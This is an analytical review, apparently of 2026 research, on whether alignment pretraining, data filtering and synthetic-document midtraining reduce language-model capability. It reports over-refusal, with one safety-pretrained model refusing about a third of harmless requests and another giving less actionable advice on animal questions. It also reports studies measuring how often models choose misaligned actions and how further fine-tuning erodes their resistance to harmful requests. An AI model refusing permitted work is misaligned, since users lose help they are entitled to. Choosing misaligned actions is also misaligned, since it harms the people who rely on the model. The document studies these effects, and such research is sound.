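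The intervention also achieved little. On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the aligned version did best and the misaligned version worst, though the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. The aligned and misaligned versions behaved about equally well on most of seven chat evaluations, and on one of them the version trained on misaligned documents behaved better. In agentic tests, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. Keeping the capability loss small is worth much less to a developer when the benefit disappears in the realistic settings that matter most.

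The two findings may have the same cause. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code teaches much of what GPQA Diamond and Codeforces measure, so it could repair any earlier damage to those skills. It could also have overridden most of what the model learned from the aligned documents, and OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning affected alignment more than the documents did. A later intervention whose effects better survived post-training might also do lasting damage to capabilities. The OpenAI result therefore supports a claim about this particular pipeline more than a general claim that adding such documents does not reduce capabilities.

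Other midtraining experiments from 2026 have focused on the benefits. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used up to a billion midtraining tokens and models of up to 110 billion parameters. In its main setting, a model chooses crews for trading ships, either to maximise profit or to follow a charter of rules. Midtraining on documents about the charter led the largest model to follow it 90% of the time when later training examples were consistent with both motives. When 2% of those examples favoured profit instead, the rate fell to 13%. These tests measure which motive a model follows, not its general capability.

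The design would still suit a measurement of capability loss. Baines and colleagues mixed their synthetic documents with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text, which should help a model retain existing knowledge. They trained their control models on the same number of tokens from unrelated documents. OpenAI's baseline did not go through the extra stage, so a difference from it could come from the additional training as well as from the documents.

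In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models, before the usual alignment training, on synthetic documents about their Model Spec, a statement of how the developer wants the model to behave. They report in their summary that this substantially reduced misaligned behaviour by agents. Anthropic describes *Teaching Claude Why*, which it published the same month, as a case study of how well safety-training techniques generalise. Both summaries bear on what such training achieves, but neither includes a capability result that would show whether it makes models less capable.

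Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, checked capability on only one benchmark, HellaSwag. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on about 2,700 synthetic documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed, which probably limits the possible damage. The original model scored 0.77 and the trained model 0.79, each with a margin of 0.042 at 95% confidence. The *p*-value was 0.733, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in four. They concluded that the training had not degraded the model's capabilities.

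Another of their results may point to a cost that HellaSwag would not detect. When asked about animals, the model trained on animal welfare documents gave less actionable recommendations than a control model trained on documents about urban density. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that it may avoid engaging with a question if animals could come to harm. They did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so the difference could be due to chance, but a reluctance to give practical advice would matter to users.

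### What a null result can rule out

The main objection to all this evidence is statistical. A difference is "not significant" when chance could easily have produced it. That can happen because the intervention has no effect or because the test is too small to detect one. A test supports the claim that the cost is negligible only if it had a good chance of detecting a loss large enough to matter. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the late variants on unfiltered data lost about 2 points on average and 6 on MMLU, so a useful test should be able to detect losses of that size.

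The HellaSwag check is the easiest to work through because Brazilek and Tidmarsh published their margins of error. Combined, these give a margin of about 6 points on the difference between the models, so the observed gain of 2 points is compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if the true loss was at least about 8.5 points. It can rule out serious damage to the model, but it could easily have missed a loss of 2 or 3 points.

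OpenAI's test on GPQA Diamond may have had a similar limitation. If each model answered the 198 questions once and got about three quarters of them right, two models would have to differ by roughly 8 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question, or averaging over many attempts, would make the test more sensitive, and OpenAI may have done both. Without its scores or its method, outsiders can't tell how small a loss the test could have detected.

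Defenders of the view have a good reply in the case of filtering. All three filtering studies found the expected loss in hazardous or medical knowledge, using the same models and the same kinds of question as in their checks for unexpected losses. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each of their two scores on weapons questions, which is small enough to detect a change of about one point. If their tests on harmless subjects were anywhere near as precise, a broad loss of several points would have been obvious. OpenAI's experiment has no comparable check, because nothing in it was expected to lower a capability score.

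The most sensitive general test with published scores is probably MMLU in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, because the benchmark has about 14,000 questions. If the choice of questions were the only source of uncertainty, it could detect a difference of little more than a point between two models. The losses of 1.7 and 1.8 points after blocklist filtering in midtraining are larger than that, although differences between training runs add further uncertainty. One of the models filtered with a classifier at that stage lost only 0.1 points, which is too little for the test to detect. On this evidence, a careful filter can leave MMLU scores almost unchanged, while a crude one probably lowers them slightly.

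Agreement between several teams is also some evidence for this view, since it is unlikely that they would all miss a large, general drop in capability. However, the teams are not entirely separate. Tomek Korbak is an author of both *Deep Ignorance* and OpenAI's post, and Rathi lists Anthropic as one of his affiliations. More importantly, most of the agreement is about removing text. For added documents, the only published checks are one HellaSwag comparison and OpenAI's statement about two benchmarks, and both are compatible with an average drop of 2 points.

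## The view that losses come from disturbing a tuned data mix

Tice and colleagues suggest that their aligned models may have scored lower because adding untuned text moved the pretraining data away from a local optimum, a mix that scores better than any slightly different one. They describe DCLM, the web collection they used for pretraining, as "heavily tuned" on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. If this explanation is right, adding 1% of recipes or court judgments might have lowered scores as much as adding 1% of stories about well-behaved AI. The drop would mostly reflect how closely the old mix fitted the tests, and a developer could reverse it by rebalancing the rest of the data.

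DCLM used benchmarks to help choose its text, though GSM8K played almost no part in that choice. It is much more doubtful that a tuned mix is so sensitive that adding 1% new text can lower a score by 11 points.

### How DCLM's makers chose its text

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared ways of selecting training text. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fixed the training settings at each model size so that only the data varied. They ran 416 experiments with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the small models as trials for the large ones. Across ten ways of selecting data, the scores of 1.4-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.956 with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models, so methods that did better at the smaller size usually did better at the larger one too.

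They judged each dataset mainly by three scores, CORE, MMLU and EXTENDED. CORE is the average score on 22 tasks, which they picked because even small models give a steady signal on them. EXTENDED is the average over all 53 tasks in their collection, including those in CORE. Both averages are rescaled as described earlier, so that guessing scores 0.

The finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, comes from three main steps:

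1. Simple rules, borrowed from an earlier collection called RefinedWeb, remove spam and other junk. Li and colleagues adopted these rules because RefinedWeb had beaten three other public datasets on CORE and EXTENDED.
2. A program removes duplicated text.
3. A classifier scores every remaining document for quality, and only the top 10% stay.

The researchers tried seven ways of doing the last step on 1.4-billion-parameter models. Keeping the pages that other sites link to most lowered CORE from 27.5 to 26.1. The best method raised it to 30.2 using fastText, a simple classifier that considers only which words and word pairs a document contains.

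A classifier learns from examples of good text, and benchmarks had a large influence on the choice of examples. Li and colleagues tried Wikipedia, a collection of general web pages, and a blend of both with books. They also tried 200,000 documents drawn half from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and half from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With this last set, 6.9-billion-parameter models had a CORE score of 41.0, against 35.7 with Wikipedia and 37.5 with the blend. This may be partly because questions with clear answers look much like benchmark items.

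Human judgement would have led to a different filter. Sixteen AI students and professors labelled about 500 documents as good or bad training text. A filter that closely matched their labels reached only about 28.5 on CORE, while several fastText filters passed 31. "Quality" in DCLM therefore means whatever raises these scores. This does not mean that test questions leaked into the data. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU questions and trained again, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

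### Which of the four benchmarks counted

Benchmarks also shaped the midtraining data. Almost half of it was ClimbMix, which Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CLIMB*. They sorted web text into 21 clusters by meaning and searched for the cluster shares that gave the best results on PIQA, ARC Easy and HellaSwag. The search used these benchmarks' validation questions, which are separate from the test questions.

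| Benchmark | Part in choosing DCLM's text | Part in the CLIMB search |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A main score of its own | Not a target |
| ARC Easy | One of the 22 tasks in CORE | One of three targets |
| PIQA | One of the 22 tasks in CORE | One of three targets |
| GSM8K | One of the 53 tasks in EXTENDED, and not in CORE | Not a target |

GSM8K doesn't belong with the other three because it makes up only one fifty-third of EXTENDED, and when the three scores disagreed, Li and colleagues chose the settings that did better on CORE and MMLU. Keeping the top 15% of documents instead of the top 10% would have raised EXTENDED by 0.1 points, and leaving word pairs out of the classifier would have raised it by 0.7. They also concede that models trained on DCLM are weaker at math and code, which they attribute to their focus on language understanding, and they added separate math and code collections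 when they trained their largest model.

Tice and colleagues nevertheless mark GSM8K in their results as a metric that DCLM was optimised for. For any test of their explanation, GSM8K is much closer to a held-out benchmark, one that played no part in choosing the data.

"Heavily tuned" is also a strong term for the other three benchmarks, PIQA, ARC Easy and MMLU. PIQA and ARC Easy each make up 1/22 of the CORE score. MMLU counted for more, but only with the larger models, because the 1.4-billion-parameter models all scored about 25%, the level of guessing. The argument that ARC Easy and PIQA were heavily tuned depends at least as much on ClimbMix as on CORE, because they were two of the three targets in ClimbMix.

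### What happens when data matches the tests

The best evidence that tuning can distort scores comes from Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They note that developers already select data by checking benchmark results and trying again, so they openly selected data to match benchmarks. They took training questions from a set of benchmarks, measured how similar each of 10 million web documents was to those questions, and trained a classifier to find the most similar documents in the whole collection. They then kept the top 10% of the text, the same share that DCLM's makers kept.

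One version targeted ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC Easy and PIQA. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of the targeted text averaged 66.5% on the ten, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on text chosen by DCLM's classifier. On 39 other benchmarks, the first model scored 44.2% and the DCLM model scored 46.3%. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

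Choosing training data to match a narrower target produced models with narrower abilities. In a smaller run, a model trained on text chosen to resemble MMLU questions scored 53.0% on MMLU, while one trained on text chosen to resemble PIQA questions scored 27.0% on MMLU, barely above guessing.

This supports part of the view. Scores on tuned benchmarks can overstate how good a dataset is in general, and a change that lowers them may raise scores on other benchmarks. But Mizrahi and colleagues changed which tenth of the web the model read, so their results don't show that a small addition to a tuned dataset would have a large effect.

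### How developers search for the best shares

The idea of a local optimum comes from research that treats the shares in a data mix as numbers to optimise. Every mix leads to a trained model, and every model has a score, so in principle the score is a function of the shares. Nobody can calculate this function directly, because each value would require training a full-sized model. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the usual way round the problem:

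1. Train many small models, each on a different mix, and score them all.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the score from the shares.
3. Find the shares for which the formula predicts the best score.

Chen and colleagues developed their version for the pretraining of Olmo 3, an open model family. They tested it on DCLM, divided into 24 topics, and aimed to improve the average score over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common sense. The mixes ranked in nearly the same order when tested on models with as few as 15 million parameters as on models with a billion, but results from models with 1 million parameters were unreliable. The number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. Their standard recipe uses three for every source plus three more, or 75 for the 24 topics. Diao and colleagues instead work in rounds, using the results of each round to choose the next mixes.

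Li and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline from one source, Common Crawl, without a search like this. They picked the best of a handful of filters and thresholds, but they didn't keep adjusting the share of each topic until no further change helped. The topic shares are a by-product of the quality classifier. "Local optimum" therefore describes the shares inside ClimbMix reasonably well, but the pretraining data only loosely. It is still worth working out what would follow if DCLM was at an optimum, because the view is simplest in that case.

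### A small shift near the optimum

Let *w* be the best mix, with share *w*ᵢ for source *i*, and let *S*(*w*) be the tuned score. Now change each share by a small amount *d*ᵢ. The shares must still add up to 1, so the changes add up to 0. For small changes, the new score is approximately

*S*(*w* + *d*) ≈ *S*(*w*) + Σ *v*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + ½ Σ *h*ᵢⱼ*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ.

Here *v*ᵢ is the marginal value of source *i*, the rate at which the score rises as its share grows. The first sum, the first-order term, is proportional to the size of the shift. The numbers *h*ᵢⱼ describe how the marginal values change, and the term containing them grows with the square of the shift.

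At the best mix, every source in use has the same marginal value. If code were worth more than news, the developer could raise the score by taking a little share from news and giving it to code, and the mix would not have been the best one. So every *v*ᵢ equals some common value *v*, and the first-order term becomes *v* times the sum of the changes, which is zero. Only the squared term remains. For a shift of size *t* in a given direction, the loss is therefore

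loss ≈ *c* × *t*²,

where *c* depends on the direction.

Suppose that moving 10% of the mix from one kind of text to another lowers the score by 2 points. Then *c* is 2 / 0.1² = 200, and moving 1% in the same way lowers the score by 200 × 0.01² = 0.02 points. A shift one tenth as large causes one hundredth of the loss because the score curve is smooth and nearly flat near its optimum. Even a carefully tuned mix is therefore robust to small changes in the sources that the developer tuned.

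The result applies to the average that the developer optimised, not to each benchmark in it. At the best mix, more code might help one benchmark and hurt another by the same amount. A small shift could then lower PIQA in proportion to the size of the shift, provided other tasks in the average gained. An 11-point fall on both PIQA and ARC Easy would take about 1.7 points off CORE after rescaling. If CORE were at an optimum, the other 20 tasks, none of which Tice and colleagues ran, would have to gain an average of 1.8 rescaled points each to make up for this.

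Held-out scores also lack this protection, because the developer never balanced the sources for them. One source usually helps them more than another, so a small shift between sources can raise or lower them in proportion to its size. If a 10% shift changes a held-out score by 2 points, a 1% shift changes it by 0.2 points, ten times the effect on the tuned average. For small shifts among familiar sources, the tuned average should therefore change less than held-out scores.

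### Text from outside the search

Synthetic stories about aligned AI were not among the sources that anyone considered when choosing DCLM or ClimbMix. Suppose that a developer gives such text a share *e* and shrinks every other source in proportion. If its marginal value is *v*ₙ, the score changes by roughly

*e* × (*v*ₙ − *v*),

plus a term in *e*². Nothing forces the bracket to be zero. If the new text is worth more than the existing text, the score rises. If it is worth less, the score falls in proportion to the share, so when 10% of it costs 2 points, 1% costs 0.2.

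Changing the pretraining data seems more likely to lower scores on tuned benchmarks than to raise them. The developer selected the existing text because it helps on those benchmarks, so most other text will help less. The developer did not select it for held-out benchmarks, so the new text could easily help more on those.

An experiment by Li and colleagues fits this reasoning well. They replaced a third of several web datasets with text from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the resulting mixes. The change raised CORE by 2.2 points for C4, an older and less selective dataset, and by 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. When they ran the extra sources through DCLM's own classifier and added them one at a time, each still lowered CORE, by between 0.2 points for arXiv and 1.7 for GitHub.

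Text that most people would call excellent thus lowered scores when it replaced part of the most carefully selected dataset, much as Tice and colleagues suggest. EXTENDED also fell, by 1.0 point, so the loss wasn't confined to the tasks in CORE. The size of the effect supports their explanation less. Replacing a third of the data lowered scores by about a point, so replacing 1% in the same way would lower them by about 0.04 points if the loss were proportional to the share replaced, and by less if it grew with the square of that share.

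Tice and colleagues also added their documents without removing any ordinary text, so any harm must have come from training on the new documents or from some other difference between the runs.

### Lucky runs

Tuning can also inflate a score through chance, regardless of how performance depends on the mix. If a developer compares ten equally good mixes with one training run each, and chance moves each score by about half a point (one standard deviation), the best score will on average be about 0.8 points above the mix's true level. A developer who picks that mix and publishes its score will then overstate how good it is.

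Luck may well have affected DCLM's published scores. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs, and some of their choices rested on differences of about a point. Luck in the original run would explain why a later team failed to reproduce a published score. But it can't explain a gap between two models that the later team trained itself, because that luck doesn't carry over to new models trained on the same data.

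Tice and colleagues compared their aligned models with a baseline that was not one of the runs used to choose DCLM, so the baseline did not benefit from this luck. It would still benefit if the filter was overfitted to particular test questions. For example, if the filter keeps pages that help with the specific questions in PIQA, those pages will help every model trained on them, including the baseline. This overfitting is part of what was tuned, and adding new text could in principle disturb it.

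### What the view predicts

The explanation can be tested through three predictions. Averaged over many benchmarks, tuned scores should fall more than held-out scores. Some held-out scores should rise and others fall. Most of the loss should disappear if the developer re-tunes the rest of the mix around the new text.

Re-tuning a mix after adding a source doesn't always require a complete new search. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues keep the old sources in the same proportions to one another and search only for the new source's share. Over five changes to a collection that grew to 64 sources, this approach achieved 95% of the improvement from a complete new search, with 74% fewer small training runs. Re-tuning some of the old sources as well achieved 98%, with 67% fewer runs. A developer adding safety documents would have to fix their share in advance, because a search that rewards only benchmark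 scores could drop them.

If the old mix was at an optimum, re-tuning can recover little of the loss. The sources in such a mix all have the same marginal value, so exchanging one for another gains nothing at first order. Re-tuning can recover only the part of the loss that grows with the square of the text's share of the mix, which is tiny at a 1% share. Any part proportional to the share would remain, and the text itself would be the cause. If the old mix was not at an optimum, re-tuning could raise the score much more, but it would also raise the baseline's score, so a fair comparison has to re-tune both.

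### Eleven points from one per cent of the text

The end-to-end aligned model lost 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA after an addition of 1%. By the squared rule, adding 2% of such text would quadruple the loss to 44 points, which would cut ARC Easy from 85% to 41% and put PIQA far below chance. No developer could work with data that sensitive, and nothing in the experiments on data selection suggests that DCLM is.

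Filtering replaced more than 9% of the pretraining data in Tice and colleagues' filtered baseline, yet scores fell by only 2 points on ARC Easy and 1 point on PIQA. This change was about nine times as large as the addition of synthetic text and did much less damage, although it shifted the data in a different direction.

The results of Mizrahi and colleagues put a rough ceiling on what tuning could have contributed. In their 1.4-trillion-token runs, they also trained a model on the same web collection without any quality classifier:

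| Text selection | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 54.6 | 77.8 | 80.7 |
| DCLM's classifier | 63.1 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Targeted at the ten benchmarks | 62.6 | 82.9 | 83.2 |

DCLM's classifier raised ARC Easy by 3.6 points and had no effect on PIQA. Even if the synthetic documents had cancelled the classifier's entire effect, PIQA should not have moved and ARC Easy should have lost about 4 points. In smaller runs that each targeted one benchmark, the PIQA score ranged from 71.4% to 82.6%, depending on the target. Producing that 11-point gap took two different selections from the whole web collection.

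These comparisons are not exact. Mizrahi and colleagues tested base models, whereas Tice and colleagues tested theirs after post-training, when the unfiltered baseline scored only 66% on PIQA. The midtraining data was also tuned more directly on PIQA and ARC Easy than DCLM was, so disturbing it could lower those scores more. But the synthetic text made up only about 1% of the midtraining data too.

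A weaker version of this view could still be true. New text from outside the search can lower scores roughly in proportion to its share of the mix, so a loss of a few tenths of a point would be unsurprising if that share were 1%. For the loss to reach 11 points, the documents would have to harm those skills, which is far worse than teaching the model nothing. The loss would then be a real effect of the data rather than a side effect of moving away from a tuned mix. If the documents are not that harmful, much of the fall must come from something else, such as the different order of the training data, which Tice and colleagues also mention.

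PIQA scores fell about equally with aligned and misaligned documents, which fits the view that losses come from disturbing the data mix. But they did not fall on the filtered corpus, and it is hard to see why that corpus would be less sensitive to disturbance.

The view is most plausible for continued pretraining, where synthetic documents made up half of the tokens. A shift that large could lower capability even if the original mix was optimal. But the aligned and misaligned variants changed the mix's proportions equally, so the shift alone can't explain why MMLU scores fell further with the aligned documents.

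## The view that changed data carries a real price

Some of the loss from changing pretraining data may be a real, non-negligible drop in capability rather than a side effect of disturbing a tuned mix. If so, that loss would appear on held-out benchmarks as well as tuned ones, and re-tuning the rest of the mix would not remove it.

Changing pretraining data could plausibly make a model less capable in four ways. A filter may remove useful knowledge along with its target, or the new material may take up capacity that the model would have used for something else. Synthetic text may be too repetitive to teach much, and training on it late may overwrite what the model learned earlier. The remedy depends on the cause, since a developer can prevent forgetting by mixing in more ordinary text, whereas a shortage of capacity may require a larger model.

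### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

An experiment from August 2026 is relevant to all four. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) put safety text inside ordinary documents instead of adding separate ones. It started with 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, the open collection behind Olmo 3, and used a classifier to score every document for harm from 0 to 5. It then selected all documents that scored 3 or more, plus an equal amount of harmless text, which together made up about 10% of the documents.

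A language model then read the beginning of each selected document and, guided by a constitution of 35 articles, wrote a short first-person comment on it, called a reflection. The researchers inserted each reflection partway through its document, after a marker that also opens the assistant's turn in later chat training. They wanted the model being trained to learn a character with known values during pretraining, so that post-training would only have to attach the assistant to that character. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text.

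Minder and colleagues trained five models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and five with 3 billion parameters on all 500 billion. They use "midtraining" to mean the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero.

| Model | Most of pretraining | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |
| Filtered | Ordinary text, with nothing learned from harmful documents | The same |
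| Token-zero | Reflections throughout | Reflections throughout |
| Midtraining | Ordinary text | All the reflections |
| Combined | Reflections throughout | All the reflections a second time |

Every model then had the same supervised fine-tuning. On a test where models choose the one action out of four that fits the constitution, the larger token-zero model scored 66.7% and the vanilla model 55.2%. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the token-zero model chose the risky action 18 points less often. The smaller model gained only 2 points there. If the benefit grows this much with scale, the loss of capability might grow too, so the larger models' scores matter more.

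This comparison is cleaner than the one by Tice and colleagues, because the vanilla, filtered and token-zero models processed the same documents in the same order. The researchers also prevented the model from using an inserted reflection as context for the rest of the document, so the reflection didn't interfere with what the model learned from the text after it.

Minder and colleagues tested the base models on nine capability benchmarks and the post-trained models on seven, including MMLU, PIQA and GSM8K. They found performance "broadly similar" across the five models at both sizes, except for a small drop at 3 billion parameters in the two models that had the extra reflections in midtraining. The smaller models showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that it may be random variation, or that the model may use capacity for the persona that would otherwise hold factual knowledge.

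They discuss the drop without putting a number on it. They also found that replacing their post-training data with the original answers to the same prompts changed average capability by up to 1.6 points, so a loss of about a point would be no larger than the effect of a routine choice in post-training. Their margins of error reflect the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, so the drop could still be due to chance.

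The method also used a lot of compute. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain one of the larger models. That figure depends on the amount of text annotated, not on the size of the model trained on it, so it would be a much smaller share of a frontier model's compute budget. For a small developer, though, it may be a more serious objection than the drop in scores.

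### Useful knowledge removed with the filtered text

To check how often their classifier flagged harmless documents, Minder and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-label 975 documents that the classifier had given the top score for harm. It rated fewer than 3% of them as severely harmful and 61% as safe or nearly so. Typical false positives included source code and safety data sheets, which a model could well learn from.

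The filtered model learned nothing from any document scoring 3 or more, and the researchers did not replace that text, so it had 5.5% less to learn from than the vanilla model. Much of the lost text was harmless, yet the two models' capability scores were broadly similar. This is a stricter test than most filtering experiments, in which replacement text partly makes up for what the filter removes, and it is good evidence that the accidental losses are small on general benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about specialised skills. None of the benchmarks tests programming, for example, so a loss from the missing source code could have gone unnoticed.

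Capability losses are easier to find in subjects close to the one being filtered. The earlier experiments on hazardous biology and medicine found small losses in neighbouring subjects. In medicine, this happened even with token-level filtering. Those losses are probably real, because a model can't learn facts from text it isn't trained on. Whether a developer should accept them depends on how much the neighbouring subject matters to its users. A small loss in virology is reasonable to accept in a general assistant, but not in a model that a hospital laboratory relies on.

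Harmful text may also be useful for safety. In a preliminary post about the smaller models, also titled *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Jiao and colleagues argue that removing toxic documents can leave a model with no concept of what is unsafe. Tice and colleagues cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) for the similar idea that more undesirable text early in training can make undesirable behaviour easier to remove in post-training. One of their own results is consistent with this. After post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained end-to-end on documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered baseline.

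That result does not extend to text added late. With the same prompt, the models trained on the misaligned documents only in midtraining or continued pretraining chose the misaligned action in 42% and 43% of cases, respectively. But if early exposure does help, removing bad text could make post-training harder. The developer would then have to do additional safety training, which no capability benchmark would show.

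An ablation by Minder and colleagues on the smaller model supports the same conclusion. They kept the reflections on harmful documents but stopped the model from learning to predict the documents themselves. The model then scored close to the vanilla model on the constitution test. The reflections seem to have worked partly because the model was also learning from the text they commented on.

The best reply to the argument about lost knowledge is that developers don't have to remove the text. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues instead labelled pretraining text by how well it matched human preferences, so that the model learned what to write under each label. A developer can then use the label for desirable text to request that kind. Reflections develop this idea by replacing the label with a reason.

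Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several such methods. They filtered web text, rewrote unsafe documents as safer ones, tagged harmful content with a special marker, and added examples of refusals and moral education. When Minder and colleagues tested the resulting model, SafeLM, it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own small models and a real drawback for users. But when they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the rate fell to 17.3%, and its resistance to attacks fell too. Most of the excess refusals therefore seem to have come from SafeLM's original post-training and not from its pretraining data.

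### Capacity spent on the new material

A model has a fixed number of parameters, so if it uses some of them to represent how a well-behaved AI thinks, it may have fewer left for chemistry or arithmetic. Minder and colleagues propose that their midtraining models face this trade-off. The resulting loss of capability would be real, and it would be hard to avoid because the capacity would go to what the developer wanted the model to learn.

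The researchers' own results are hard to reconcile with the idea that representing the persona used up capacity. The token-zero model acquired the persona more thoroughly than the midtraining model did. It followed the constitution better, and its ranking of moral values changed. If the idea were right, the token-zero model should have lost at least as much capability, yet the researchers report a drop only for the midtraining and combined models. Those two models share the late stage of training on reflections. The midtraining model's values barely changed, so it apparently lost capability without gaining much of a persona.

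Model size is a second problem for this view. Smaller models have less spare capacity, so their scores should drop more, but only the larger models' scores dropped. This may be partly because the larger models were closer to capacity. The 3-billion-parameter models processed about 167 tokens per parameter, and the smaller ones only about 59. The smaller models may also have known too little for a slight loss of factual knowledge to show up in their scores.

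In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the aligned documents seem too simple to take up much of the model's capacity, because they all elaborate on the same 2,671 scenarios. Suppose a thousand tokens were enough to explain a scenario fully, including both options and the reasons for choosing between them. All the scenarios would then need fewer than 3 million tokens, compared with the 550 billion in ordinary pretraining and midtraining. The model also has to learn the documents' style and wording, but it sees most of the documents only once and is unlikely to memorise many.

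Capacity also can't easily explain why the losses moved between benchmarks. Adding aligned text end-to-end mainly lowered ARC Easy and PIQA scores with the unfiltered corpus, but GSM8K scores once a filter had removed other discussion of AI. A model short of capacity should lose roughly the same skills in both cases. A capacity trade-off may still matter in very small models, or in models that have to learn a far more detailed persona, but neither experiment gives much reason to think it caused these losses.

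### Repetitive text that teaches little

Tice and colleagues trained their end-to-end models on about 2,800 aligned documents for each scenario, and the models probably had little left to learn after the first few hundred.

But these documents were added to the ordinary text, so if the model learned nothing from them, they would only have wasted about 1% of the computing power. To lower the scores, they would have to do some harm, perhaps by drawing the model towards a narrow style of writing. Repetition limits that harm, because once a model predicts a familiar kind of passage well, further examples change its parameters only slightly.

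The documents about misaligned AI help test this explanation because they came from the same procedure as the aligned ones, so they should be about as repetitive. The table shows the change in the seven-benchmark average from the unfiltered baseline, in percentage points. The differences in the last column are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| When the documents were added | Aligned documents | Misaligned documents | Aligned minus misaligned |
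|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | −4.6 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Midtraining only | −2.1 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Continued pretraining only | −1.9 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Misaligned documents lowered the end-to-end average by 3.3 points, nearly three quarters of the loss with aligned documents. Most of the loss with aligned documents therefore probably comes from something the two variants share, not from teaching a model to behave well. The cause could be the synthetic prose or each variant's new pretraining run with reshuffled data, and the scores can't separate the two. Placebo documents, matched in style but without the content about AI, would show the effect of the prose if the order of the ordinary data stayed the same.

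The aligned average is about a point lower in all three rows. Aligned content may slightly reduce capability, but the three comparisons are not independent. They use documents from the same two sets, and the four late models also start from the same pretraining checkpoint. The gap also comes from different benchmarks, which makes a real effect of aligned content harder to believe. In the late variants it comes mainly from MMLU, whereas the end-to-end models have the same MMLU score and differ most on GSM8K and ARC Easy.

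If repetition turns out to be harmful, the simplest remedy is to use fewer documents. Tice and colleagues tracked their base models through midtraining and found that the misalignment rate usually reached its final level relatively early. They take this as some evidence that much less synthetic text would have worked about as well. A developer could stop adding documents once the rate levels off and avoid any harm from the rest.

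Another remedy is to make the text more varied. Minder and colleagues wrote more than 51 million reflections, each in response to a particular document, and revised their instructions to remove formulaic openings and mere summaries. Their token-zero models had no reported loss of capability. This fits the idea that variety helps, but the reflections also took up a smaller share of the training text, about half a per cent. The experiment did not vary repetition separately, so it can't show which of the two made the difference.

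### Forgetting during late training

When a model trains on a narrow kind of text, the adjustments that help it predict that text can undo earlier learning. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is replay, or mixing some of the earlier data back in. The danger is greatest late in training, because little ordinary text remains to repair the damage.

Minder and colleagues showed the reverse case, in which further training made models forget safety behaviour. They trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, and the rate of successful attacks on one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When they repeated the training with 3,000 safety examples replayed from the original post-training data, the rate was again about 2%.

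The chemistry training also changed how the models answered multiple-choice questions. The total probability the vanilla model put on the four answer letters fell from 86% to 12%, because it now tended to begin a sentence instead. The token-zero model's score on the constitution test fell to 40%, but rose to about 56% when the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer and let the model complete it. Much of the apparent loss was therefore a change in the form of the answer, and the first score alone would greatly overstate how much the model had forgotten.

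Forgetting is a plausible explanation for the small drop in the larger midtraining models. Their last stage of training replaced the vanilla model's and ran for nearly three times as many steps. In the main text, Minder and colleagues say that the reflections were mixed into this stage and that the midtraining and token-zero models learned from exactly the same tokens. But in an appendix, they describe a stage in which the model learns only from the reflections. If the appendix is correct, these models missed the last tenth of ordinary training, and a slight loss of general capability would be expected.

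The smaller models are evidence against this explanation, because their last stage was longer by the same proportion and they showed no drop. They had also learned less, so they may have had less to forget. But a slight loss in one pair of models and none in the other could easily be chance.

Too little replay of ordinary text probably did not cause the MMLU loss in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Ordinary text made up about 99% of the tokens in midtraining but only half in continued pretraining, yet the aligned variants from both stages lost the same amount. Within continued pretraining, the misaligned variant had as much replay as the aligned one and lost far less.

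Later training may also restore what a model forgot, as it could have in OpenAI's experiment. For developers who do a lot of post-training, forgetting is therefore probably the least worrying of the four mechanisms and the easiest to prevent.

The possible capability cost affects when to add safety text. Minder and colleagues cite *When should we introduce safety interventions during pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that earlier interventions produce more robust models. Their own results are mixed. Reflections added from the start improved the model's values more, but reflections added in midtraining protected at least as well against attacks. If late training on safety text causes a loss through forgetting, adding the same text from the beginning should avoid most of that loss, because the model then trains on hundreds of billions of ordinary tokens afterwards.

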